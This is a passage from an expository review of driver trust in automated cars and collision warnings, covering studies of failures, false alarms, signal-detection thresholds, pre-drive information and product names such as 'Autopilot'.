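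Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk, in their behaviour as well as their ratings. However, the car drove worse in the second drive, so part of the change may be a response to the swerves rather than to the rain or the money, and the design can't separate them. All participants also did the drives in the same order. The researchers argue that this should have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use.

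In the third drive, the car failed twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half of the drivers experienced these failures early, after roughly 4 and 9 kilometres, and the other half late, after roughly 22 and 27 kilometres. The researchers tracked trust in the 20 drivers with early failures, who still had most of the drive ahead of them. Trust fell significantly after the first swerve. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. The researchers conclude that it fully recovered.

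The second swerve apparently did not lower trust again, although the asymmetric rule predicts that it would. Ebinger and colleagues explain the recovery through drivers' mental models, their understanding of what the system does and why. An unexpected failure contradicts the model at once, and trust returns as the driver fits the failure into it. On this account, a second swerve of the same kind would surprise drivers less, especially as the first had ended harmlessly.

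Drivers also looked at the road more when the failures began, but by the end of the drive they were watching the video about as much as at the start. The researchers had expected monitoring to fall slowly, since trust recovered slowly, but it fell as quickly as it had risen. They say they can't tell from their data whether gaze really adjusts faster than trust.

"Full recovery" also means only that trust returned to the level of people who had barely used this version of the system. Drivers gave the rating before the first failure within about two minutes of starting, and the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version. There was no third drive without failures to show how much higher trust would have risen.

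### Early and late failures

In Ebinger and colleagues' study, trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. They had also expected an early failure to do more damage, because drivers would not yet understand the system well enough to make sense of it. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is wide with 20 drivers per group. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true drop could be up to 12 percentage points larger after early failures, or up to 19 points larger after late ones.

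Earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more. Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the studies measured trust. The study that found late failures more harmful used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in participants' minds. The other added up ratings from the whole session. Trust recovered slowly, so an early failure lowered many ratings, while a late failure lowered only the few left before the session ended.

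The asymmetric rule shows how both results can come from the same process. Suppose that trust starts at 0.80 and the assistant handles 30 cases with a single failure, either in case 5 or in case 25:

| Measure of trust | Failure in case 5 | Failure in case 25 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the session | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Average over the session | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Points lost at the failure | 0.33 | 0.38 |
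| Share of trust lost at the failure | 40% | 40% |

The late failure looks worse on a final questionnaire, and the early one looks worse in a session average, although the same rule applies to both. The number of points lost is also misleading, because trust has had longer to grow before a late failure and has further to fall. Ebinger and colleagues therefore used the percentage drop. It is the fairest of the four measures for judging how a driver reacts to the failure itself, but a manufacturer who wants to know whether people will use the system tomorrow might care more about trust at the end.

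A failure after a long good record should hardly matter to the ideal learner, so the similar percentages fit the asymmetric rule better. But 15 minutes is a short record, and drivers who have used a system for a year may react differently.

### Ratings that follow accuracy, and choices that don't

If people adjust their trust to a system's performance, they should trust a more accurate system more, whatever they thought of it at first. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 42 students, who watched videos of a simulated car instead of driving. Half first saw ten videos in which the car coped every time, to induce overtrust, while the other half saw ten failures, to induce undertrust. Everyone then watched 20 more videos with one, four or six failures, so the system was right 95%,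 80% or 70% of the time. Each participant completed three sessions, two days apart, one for each accuracy level.

Every video paused before the critical moment, and participants said whether they would like to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer, and then they rated their trust in that situation on six items. The ratings closely followed the car's accuracy, and starting with ten successes rather than ten failures made no difference on average. Participants who had started with ten failures took until about the fourth video to adjust, while those who had started with ten successes took until about the second.

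The takeover choices showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy had no significant effect on them, but the first ten videos had a lasting effect. Participants who started with successes more often gave first answers that matched the car's performance, while those who started with failures more often changed their answers after seeing the outcome. Ayoub and colleagues take this as a sign that reliance can remain biased after stated trust has adjusted to the system's accuracy.

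A simpler explanation is that participants may have judged each clip on its own. Their ratings fell sharply at each failure and rose again at the next success, even after two failures in a row, and they rated, for instance, whether the car had reacted appropriately. Someone who forgot every earlier clip and simply gave good clips high marks and bad clips low marks would also produce averages that follow accuracy. The ratings may therefore show that people can tell a crash from a safe manoeuvre, but reveal little about what they expect from the car next.

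The behavioural evidence is weak too. Participants did not control a car and had nothing at stake. Failures occurred only in bad weather, which was rare in the videos where the car succeeded, so participants could have used the weather to decide when to take over. The measure of agreement, as the paper defines it, mixes willingness to rely on the car with skill at predicting when it will fail.

### One failure in seven drives

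Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, put 122 students in a simulator for seven drives, mostly of five to six minutes, and gave them a 24-item trust questionnaire after each. Mishler and Chen (2020) point out in *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems* that the usual ratings before and after an experiment can't show how trust grows, declines and is repaired. The participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. Six of the drives went perfectly, but at the end of the fourth they came upon a construction zone in their lane. The car steered around it for one group, beeped about six seconds ahead to request a takeover for another, and drove on without warning for a third.

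Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it fell in both groups whose car had not dealt with the hazard, then partly recovered, mostly during the next drive. The asymmetric rule also predicts incomplete recovery, because the last three drives contained only about 15 potential hazards, but it predicts a steady rise rather than an early gain that levels off.

Takeover requests reduced trust about as much as silent failures did, although the data were too uncertain to show that the effects were equal. Yet 98% of drivers who got a request avoided a crash, compared with 38% of those who got none. A takeover request means that a Level 3 system is working as designed, so the drop in trust poorly reflects the request's value. Mishler suggests that drivers may interpret an unexplained request as a fault.

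Trust can also rise after takeover requests. In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 drivers went through four requests while doing a task on a tablet, and trust rose among those who had started with low trust. Part of this rise could have happened anyway, because people selected for a low first score tend to score higher the next time. The drivers had also practised a takeover beforehand and knew requests were coming. Higher trust was associated with more work on the tablet but no clear delay in taking over, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest delay.

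Two differences could explain why trust recovered fully in Ebinger's study but not in Mishler's. The swerves in Ebinger's study ended by themselves, whereas most of Mishler's drivers who got no warning crashed. Mishler also asked participants to judge the system over all drives together, which keeps an old failure relevant, while Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust at that moment. Drivers must notice a failure for it to affect their trust, and *Under pressure* found that a ransomware message on the car's screen lowered trust more than turn signals that silently failed. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) found that a warning system's missed hazards lowered trust but its false alarms did not.

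### Expecting a machine to be perfect

One explanation for steep falls in trust is that people expect machines, unlike humans, to make no mistakes. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. It might also explain why people underuse automated aids they say they prefer.

A steep fall in trust can be a reasonable response to failure for someone who starts with this belief. Suppose a driver thinks there is an even chance that the system is perfect, but otherwise starts with the same beliefs as the ideal learner. After 19 successes, the driver puts the chance of a failure in the next case at about 0.2%. One failure rules out perfection and raises that estimate fortyfold, to 9%. The same failure raises the ideal learner's estimate from 5% to 9%. Both now have the same opinion of the system, but the driver has lost far more trust because of the mistaken starting belief.

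Errors on easy tasks seem to damage trust more than errors on hard ones. Mishler describes a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which people used an automated aid to find target letters among other letters. People trusted and relied on the aid less, and became more confident in themselves, when it erred on searches they found easy than when it erred on hard ones. They may have reasoned that an aid that misses obvious targets can't be much good at anything. This inference is unsafe for machines, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a computer and vice versa. If a car fails to brake for a stopped truck in daylight, which any attentive driver could easily see, drivers may lose trust even in functions that the car performs well.

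Mishler tried to test the effect of difficulty by having some participants drive in the dark, but they did not rate these drives as harder, and their trust did not differ. His participants also showed little sign of expecting perfection. Their trust started out moderate and grew with experience, whereas people who expected a flawless car should have started near the top of the scale.

### Recovery as calibration, and recovery as forgetting

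Ebinger and colleagues see the return of trust as a sign of good calibration, because trust tracked what the system could do from moment to moment. They worry more that trust recovers slowly, since drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they recommend helping drivers to recalibrate. Whether trust should recover faster depends on what caused the failure. Trust should return in full after a temporary fault that has since been repaired, but if the same conditions will cause the same failure again, a driver who regains full trust has failed to learn from it.

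The participants had no information about why the car had swerved out of its lane twice in a quarter of an hour, yet they went back to watching videos at their earlier rate. An ideal learner would have stayed more cautious than before the first swerve unless there was evidence that the fault had gone. A few minutes of normal driving were weak evidence of that, because the car had also driven normally between the two swerves.

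Trust can also change while a driver isn't using the system. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (2023), trust rose over a short period of use and had dropped four months later, though not to its starting level. The effect of good experiences evidently fades in part. It would be useful to know whether the effect of failures fades faster, because a driver who remembers smooth trips longer than failures will drift towards overtrust.

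A driver would learn better by keeping separate counts of successes and failures for each situation. For the system that handled 999 moving vehicles but not the stationary one, a single count gives an estimated reliability of 0.998. A separate count for stationary vehicles gives 1/3, however many moving vehicles the system handles. A driver who kept separate counts could recover full trust in the car on an open motorway within minutes and still look up whenever traffic ahead might be stationary. Average ratings can't distinguish this driver from one who has forgotten the failure. An experiment could distinguish them by recreating the conditions that preceded the failure and recording whether the driver looks at the road before the car makes a mistake.

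## False alarms and missed hazards

A warning system can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is a hazard (a miss). With the same sensors, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so engineers partly decide which errors drivers will encounter.

### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains this trade-off. The system uses sensor data to score how dangerous a situation looks, and sounds an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. Hazards usually score higher than safe situations, but a plastic bag blowing across the road may score higher than a stopped motorcycle. The hit rate, h, is the share of hazards that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe situations that trigger it. Lowering the threshold raises both h and f.

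Neither rate shows how likely a particular warning is to be real. That also depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of situations that are hazardous:

share of warnings that are real = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a system warns of 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and one situation in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 situations there are 100 hazards, and the system warns of 99 of them. It also warns in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9%, are real, although the system is right 99% of the time. The absence of a warning is far more reliable, since only one of the 98,902 situations without a warning is hazardous.

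The table shows the effect of moving this system's threshold without improving its sensors. The figures hold if scores for safe and hazardous situations follow bell curves of equal width. The system's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 4.65.

| Threshold | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 safe situations | Share of warnings that are real |
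|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | about 5,900 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 18 | about 10 | 89% |

For just over half of the warnings to be real, the system would have to miss about 6 hazards in 100, six times as many as with the middle threshold. Raising the share to 89% means missing nearly one hazard in five, which few engineers would accept. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance of a hazard is above about 0.1%, and most warnings will then be false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it. On the road, too, only a small proportion of collision warnings precede a near-collision, according to everyday driving data that Song and Wolfe (2026)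 cite in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

The calculation in favour of a low threshold assumes that drivers respond to a warning the same way no matter how many false ones they have heard. Much of the research on warnings tests this assumption.

### Obeying warnings and depending on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* draws a central distinction between compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance in the narrow sense (taking no precautions while the system is silent). *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends both terms because an observer can record what people do without assuming that trust caused it.

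An ideal driver's compliance with warnings would depend on the share of warnings that are real, and their reliance on silence would depend on the share of silences that are safe. With the middle threshold, 9% of warnings are real and 99.999% of silences are safe, so a driver could reasonably doubt every warning and still feel safe when the system is quiet. This reasoning leads to the claim that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance on silence.

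*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the claim with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

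Misses affected people as the claim predicts. When the miss-prone aid sounded, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as users of the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), but they tracked the target less well, apparently because they were checking the gauge themselves. They overlooked only 5% of the failures the aid missed.

False alarms impaired performance more broadly than misses did. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, while people without an aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms as real. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error before any alarm averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect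 aids was not significant, but the false-alarm group tracked clearly worse than the perfect-aid group, even in trials without an alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance.

Tracking may also have been poor because people were checking the gauge before the alarm sounded. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. People who expect an alarm within seconds, and know they will have to verify it, have good reason to check the gauge early. The researchers consider this explanation but point out that checking early should have made decisions faster, whereas they became slower. Drivers have no such reason to prepare for a collision warning that does not sound for hours. The groups were also small, with at most eight people in each.

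A single false alarm reduced compliance on a simulated motorway. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers each received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One alert was false, as can happen when an ambulance leaves its predicted route. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds, compared with 8.45 seconds for drivers who received a false alert before their first true one. By the third alert, when everyone had received one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, which did not differ significantly.

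An ideal learner who counts true and false alerts would show a similar pattern. The learner's estimate of the chance that the next alert is true falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one false alert, but it is 1/2 after one true and one false alert, in either order.

### Warnings about real near-collisions

Song and Wolfe used dashcam recordings of real hazards that would have required an immediate response. In their first experiment, 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 watched clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, and participants pressed a key as quickly as possible to show whether it was on the left or right. One block of 100 clips had no warnings. In another, 80 clips came with three short beeps, which began 500 or 250 milliseconds before the hazard started, as it started, or 100 milliseconds after. The researchers counted each hazard as starting at the first visible sign of a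 collision, such as a waiting car beginning to move into the road.

Participants located hazards faster with beeps than without them at all four timings. On average, they located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after when the beeps and the hazard began together. According to Song and Wolfe, the earliest beeps saved about 400 milliseconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 13 metres. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though the earliest beeps lowered it by about three percentage points compared with the block without warnings.

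Nobody can react to an event within 77 milliseconds, so participants must have used earlier clues in the scene to guess where the hazard would appear. This was a good strategy because every beep came before or during a real hazard. The system missed some hazards, giving no beeps in 20 of the 100 clips in the block with warnings, but participants still used the beeps they heard.

The second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers, aged 18 to 36, watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard. They pressed one key as soon as they detected a hazard and then indicated which side it was on. If they detected none, they reported that after the clip. Each driver saw 200 clips without warnings and another 200, half of which came with beeps. For one group, the system was right in 80% of clips: it sounded for 80 of the 100 hazards and gave 20 false alarms. For the other group, it was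 right in 50% of clips, so the beeps carried no information.

In clips with a hazard, neither the presence of a beep nor the reliability of the system significantly affected response speed or accuracy. Because a small study can miss a real effect, the researchers also compared how likely their results would be if beeps made no difference and if they did. The response times were about 12 times as likely if beeps made no difference, and the accuracy results were about 19 times as likely. Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate mistimed and missing warnings but ignore warnings from a system that gives false alarms.

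Participants did not completely ignore the false alarms. In clips without a hazard, they were significantly faster to report that there was none if they had heard a false alarm. They were also 1.6 percentage points less accurate in safe clips without a beep than in the block without warnings, which suggests that the system's silence did not help them.

False alarms also may not have caused the change between the experiments. The share of clips with a hazard fell from 100% to 50%, and participants had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying where it was. Average response time in comparable clips rose from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds. Participants responded correctly in over 90% of the clips, so they needed little help. Song and Wolfe suggest that warnings might be more useful to distracted or tired drivers.

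If participants did dismiss the beeps because of false alarms, the result is discouraging for real systems. In the more reliable group, 80% of beeps signaled a real hazard. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but one hazard in every 1,000 situations, only 0.4% of beeps would signal a real hazard.

Even so, studies of police-reported collisions found that forward collision warnings reduce crash rates. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different rates of false alarms. Those studies had at most eight false alarms per session, whereas Song and Wolfe's had at least 20, and people may stop responding after a certain number. Drivers also tolerate a mistaken warning more easily if they can see a plausible reason for it, such as a pedestrian who steps towards the kerb and then stops. Researchers call such warnings unnecessary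 rather than false. Participants watching a short video clip have little room for this interpretation, because they learn as soon as the clip ends that there was no hazard.

### Higher trust and more mistakes

People do not always trust a system less for its false alarms than for its misses. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, had 30 people ride in a simulated automated car that approached a junction in fog. A screen reported whether the car had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on. Participants had seven seconds to choose. They did this 16 times, with a system that was right in 100%, 75% or 50% of trials, depending on their group. Half of the trials were "false-alarm events", in which the junction was empty and the system might wrongly report an obstacle. The others were "miss events", in which a pedestrian was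 about to cross and the system might fail to report it. (One passage of the paper swaps the two descriptions, but its discussion of the results fits this version.)

Participants trusted the system slightly more in false-alarm events, rating it 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.46 in miss events. Yet they chose correctly less often in false-alarm events (95%) than in miss events (almost 100%). They also rated their own awareness of the situation lower in false-alarm events, at 2.79 compared with 3.25. Li and colleagues suggest that a miss seemed riskier because it could lead to a collision with a pedestrian, and that it was easier to notice.

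The trust result is weak. The paper reports it as significant but gives the same test statistic as for a comparison that was not significant, probably by mistake. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant, but it assumes that all 480 ratings were independent, and they came from only 30 people.

A more serious problem is that much of the pattern also appears in the group whose system never made an error. In that group, average trust was 0.09 points higher in "false-alarm events" than in "miss events", almost the same difference as in the whole sample. Awareness was 0.36 points lower, compared with 0.46 overall. For these participants, the events differed only in whether a pedestrian was there. The awareness questionnaire includes items on how complex and changeable the situation is, and a person at the roadside in fog would raise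 those ratings whatever the system did. So the ratings are poor evidence about how people respond to the two kinds of error.

The difference in success is better evidence, because it appeared only in the groups whose systems made errors. The published figures imply that participants chose wrongly in 11 of 240 false-alarm events and one of 240 miss events. Even this comparison does not separate the type of error from how easy it was to spot, since seeing a pedestrian through fog may be easier than being sure that nobody is there.

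Reliability had much larger effects. As it rose from 50% to 100%, average trust rose from 3.09 to 4.05 and awareness fell from 3.26 to 2.74. One participant with the 100% reliable system said she had practically stopped watching the road by the last few trials.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a reliability statement matters. Before each trial, participants with the 75% system read either that it had "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or that it had a relatively low chance of failure. The other groups read similar statements suited to their systems. The wording made no significant difference to trust, behaviour or awareness, even though people often react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equivalent gain. Average trust was slightly higher after the version about failure (3.56 compared with 3.47). Some participants did not notice that there were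 two versions, and one said he had grown numb to them after so many trials. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a driver would react to a single statement in a new car.

### Telling people how often the alarm is false

Precise figures might help more than phrases such as "relatively high". In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults searched sonar images of the seabed for mines, which were present in half of the images. In some blocks, an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At one setting, it gave false alarms in 12% of images without a mine and missed 22% of mines; at the other, the rates were 24% and 10%. The aid was right in 83% of images and had the same sensitivity at both settings. Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block with the aid.

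People who knew the rate trusted the aid more, but they were not significantly better at finding mines. Trust did not depend on which setting the aid used. People who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily when the aid did, although mines were equally common in both blocks. Those who knew it kept nearly the same standard throughout.

Disclosure raised trust in the aid, but the aid did not improve participants' performance once they had practised. They were right in 84% of images in their second block without it, compared with 81% with the setting that gave fewer false alarms and 82% with the setting that gave more. On the researchers' measure of sensitivity, participants did significantly worse with the setting that gave more false alarms than in that unaided block.

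Participants may have trusted the aid more because it gave half as many false alarms as the script had led them to expect. The script gave the rate as 12% or 24% of trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 6% and 12%.

False-alarm rates are easy to confuse in this way, and people can't judge how far to believe an alarm even from a correct one. In the mine-detection study, 79% of the aid's alarms were real at the setting with more false alarms, because half of the images contained mines. If only one image in 1,000 had contained mines, fewer than 1% of alarms would have been real at the same false-alarm rate. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future studies test the effect of telling operators what share of alarms are real. Drivers would find that figure more useful than a false-alarm rate, but it could also lead them to ignore the system.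 A driver who hears that 9% of warnings are real also needs to know that checking takes a second and that ignoring a real warning could be fatal.

### Choosing which errors to allow

If people trust a system more when it gives false alarms but make more mistakes with it, a designer should not choose the threshold by trust ratings. Counting mistakes is not enough either. In the study by Li and colleagues, a wrong choice in a false-alarm event meant stopping at an empty junction, while a wrong choice in a miss event meant hitting a pedestrian. Participants made 11 mistakes of the first kind and one of the second. A designer who only counted mistakes would therefore prefer the system that misses hazards, even though the one that gives false alarms would lead to fewer injuries.

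The useful measure is the harm that remains once people have responded to the system as they actually do. Let s be the chance that a driver notices a hazard in time without help, and q the chance that a warning makes a driver respond in time to a hazard they would otherwise have missed. The warnings then prevent this share of all potential crashes:

h·q·(1 − s)

In the earlier table, the low-threshold system warns of 99.9% of hazards and the high-threshold system warns of 82%. If drivers responded equally well to both, the low-threshold system would prevent more crashes. But if its thousands of false alarms make drivers less than about 82% as likely to respond to its warnings as to the other system's, the high-threshold system would prevent more. No experiment described here measures q on real roads, where a driver may hear only a few warnings a month.

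The formula also helps explain why beeps could be useless in a laboratory and useful on the road. If people watching closely notice 92% of hazards by themselves, even perfect warnings can help with only the other 8%. If a driver looking at a phone would notice only 30%, perfect warnings could help with the other 70%.

A designer can't treat s as fixed, because drivers have less reason to watch the road when a system rarely errs. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which drivers unexpectedly coped better when an oversensitive collision warning missed a hazard, because they had stopped depending on it. This is a poor reason to add false alarms, since the same drivers would also be slower to act on a real warning.

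Some changes reduce false alarms without adding as many misses. Better sensors raise d′, which allows fewer errors of both kinds. Warning later also helps, because a situation that still looks dangerous is less likely to resolve itself, but it gives up some of the time that early beeps gained in Song and Wolfe's first experiment. The system can also grade its warnings, with a mild signal for a possible hazard and an urgent one for a probable hazard. In one simulator study that Song and Wolfe cite, drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings. Automatic braking needs a higher threshold than either signal, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, whereas a driver can ignore a false beep.

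## What drivers are told about a system before they use it

Drivers form an opinion of a driving system before it first warns them or makes a mistake. They have heard its name and may have seen an advertisement or tried it at a dealership. A few have read the manual. In a 2015 framework, Hoff and Bashir called the trust that people bring to their first drive "initial learned trust", to distinguish it from the trust that develops during use.

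When failures are rare, experience corrects a false initial belief slowly and can strengthen it at first. Suppose a driver is using the car that fails at stationary vehicles, which are one in every 1,000, but has heard that it fails at only one in 10,000 and considers the two rates equally likely. After 400 vehicles, the chance of having seen no failure is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%, at the true rate and 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or 96%, at the false one. A driver who has seen no failure should therefore raise the probability of the false rate from 50% to 0.96/(0.96 + 0.67), or 59%. About two in three drivers will see no failure and become more confident in the false rate, without any mistake in their reasoning. The rest will have seen at least one failure, which is strong evidence for the true rate but may have caused a crash.

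### Two introductions to the same car

In 2017 Körber, Baseler and Bengler published an experiment on whether an introduction to the system affects what drivers do as well as what they say. Forty people drove a simulated Level 3 car on a highway for 17 minutes. The drive included three events, and the drivers had another task to do between them. Taking over was optional in the first and third events, but in the second the car would hit an obstacle unless the driver took over.

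FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a simulator company, describes a study in which one group had an introduction meant to raise trust in automated driving and the other had one meant to lower it. Both groups watched a video about automated driving, read a text and took a practice drive of about two minutes. The trust-lowering video ended with an extra scene in which someone took over in a harmless situation. The trust-lowering text described a takeover as possible at any time, while the other text described it as unlikely but possible. During the practice drive, the trust-raising group took over on an empty road, while the trust-lowering group had to take over at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle.

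The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-raising group looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. When they had to take over, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average. A car at 120 km/h covers 38 metres in that time. Their smallest time-to-collision was also 0.93 seconds shorter. Six drivers in this group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019) reports a 30% collision rate for the trust-raising group, which implies 20 drivers per group. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time.

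Sources conflict on which group took over from the car more often when doing so was optional. According to the experiment's published summary, the trust-raising group had 3.65 times the odds of taking over in the first event and 5 times the odds in the third. Realtime Technologies reports the opposite, that the trust-lowering group took control 2.5 times as often. That version fits the other results better, but the conflict makes this finding unsafe to use.

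The collisions are also hard to attribute to trust. The trust-lowering group had just practised an emergency takeover much like the one they later faced, so they may have reacted faster because they knew what to do. FAAC calls the trust-raising group the control group, but no group had a neutral introduction, so the experiment can't show whether one introduction made drivers less safe or the other made them safer. The claim that a takeover was unlikely was also misleading for this drive, in which everyone needed to take over within 17 minutes. Whichever part of the introduction mattered, the practical result for a carmaker is that two minutes of preparation and a few changed sentences were associated with a large difference in safety.

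### Explaining a malfunction in advance

*The more you know* (2019), by Kraus, Scholz and colleagues at Ulm University, reports two simulator studies of how takeovers and malfunctions affect drivers' trust. The second study also varied what drivers were told beforehand. Participants played a game on a tablet while a Level 3 car overtook other traffic on a motorway. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

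Before the first drive, people who thought the system more reliable and predictable also trusted it more, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. When nothing went wrong, trust rose over the drive by 0.69 standard deviations in the first study and 0.79 in the second. In the first study, which had 31 participants, the car also made two takeover requests. The first request lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, and trust then returned to 5.52. Trust fell again after the second request and had not recovered by the final rating, though that rating is harder to compare with the earlier ones because it used a longer version of the questionnaire.

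Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for some participants. It sounded and displayed an alert, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the second study, which had 47 participants, the researchers told half of the drivers beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and cause a malfunction, and let them experience one in a practice drive. The other half knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The table gives average trust in the groups that experienced the malfunction.

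| Group | Practised a malfunction | Knew the cause | Trust before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | yes | no | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second study, little information | no | no | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second study, full information | yes | yes | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The fall and recovery were statistically significant in the first two groups but not in the third. The effects in the first two were large (partial η² of 0.51 and 0.36, where 0.14 is conventionally considered large). Kraus, Scholz and colleagues conclude that information given in advance can prevent the loss of trust, because the malfunction no longer contradicts what the driver expects. The first study offers some further support. Its drivers had practised a malfunction without being told the cause and still lost trust, so practice alone does not seem to be enough.

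The evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies. The two groups in the second study had 11 and 12 members, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Comparing the size of the dip in the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.14, by a rough calculation from the published figures. In addition, the rating just after the malfunction used the longer questionnaire, and trust dipped slightly at that point in some groups whose car had worked perfectly.

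Information about malfunctions did not significantly reduce initial trust. Informed drivers began at 5.19 and the others at 5.33, though with so few people a true reduction of 0.7 points remains possible. The warning also did not convince all the informed drivers. When asked afterwards how much they had expected the malfunction, they averaged 3.82, below the middle of the scale, compared with 2.39 for the uninformed.

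These studies measured trust, not behaviour, and the malfunction was mild, since the car announced it and stopped safely by itself. Such an event gives drivers little reason to trust the car less, so an explanation that keeps trust steady is useful. If the car had failed to see a truck, steady trust would be a bad result. Later work also suggests that the explanation affects how far trust falls more than where it ends up. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers regained their trust within one drive after more alarming failures that nobody had explained to them. Small changes in phrasing may also have little effect, as Li and colleagues found for statements about reliability.

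### What drivers infer from a name

Every driver encounters a system's product name, even though most get no practice drive in a simulator. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation. Interviewers asked each driver which activities would be safe while using each of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five. They gave only the systems' names, not the make of car, according to NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019).

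Drivers were more likely to think each activity in the survey was safe with a system called "Autopilot", Tesla's name, than with any other name tested. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura. About 800 people answered for each name, so the sampling error is only about 3.5 percentage points either way.

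Because the interviewers assigned names at random, the differences must have come from the names and whatever people already associated with them. A respondent may have seen a video of someone asleep in a Tesla, and "Autopilot" would remind them of it even if the interviewer did not mention the brand. The survey also measured the opinions of the general public, few of whom had used such a system. Someone who buys the car has many other chances to learn that they must keep their hands on the wheel.

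Owners still differ by brand in what they consider safe. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were the most likely to say that something unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and users of ProPILOT Assist were the least likely. The IIHS thinks that design and marketing contributed, and points to commercials in which Super Cruise drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The name is a less likely cause, since Teoh found little variation among the four names other than Autopilot. The survey can't isolate the effect of the commercials, because Super Cruise does allow hands-free driving and its owners were mostly men.

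### Advertisements and owner's manuals

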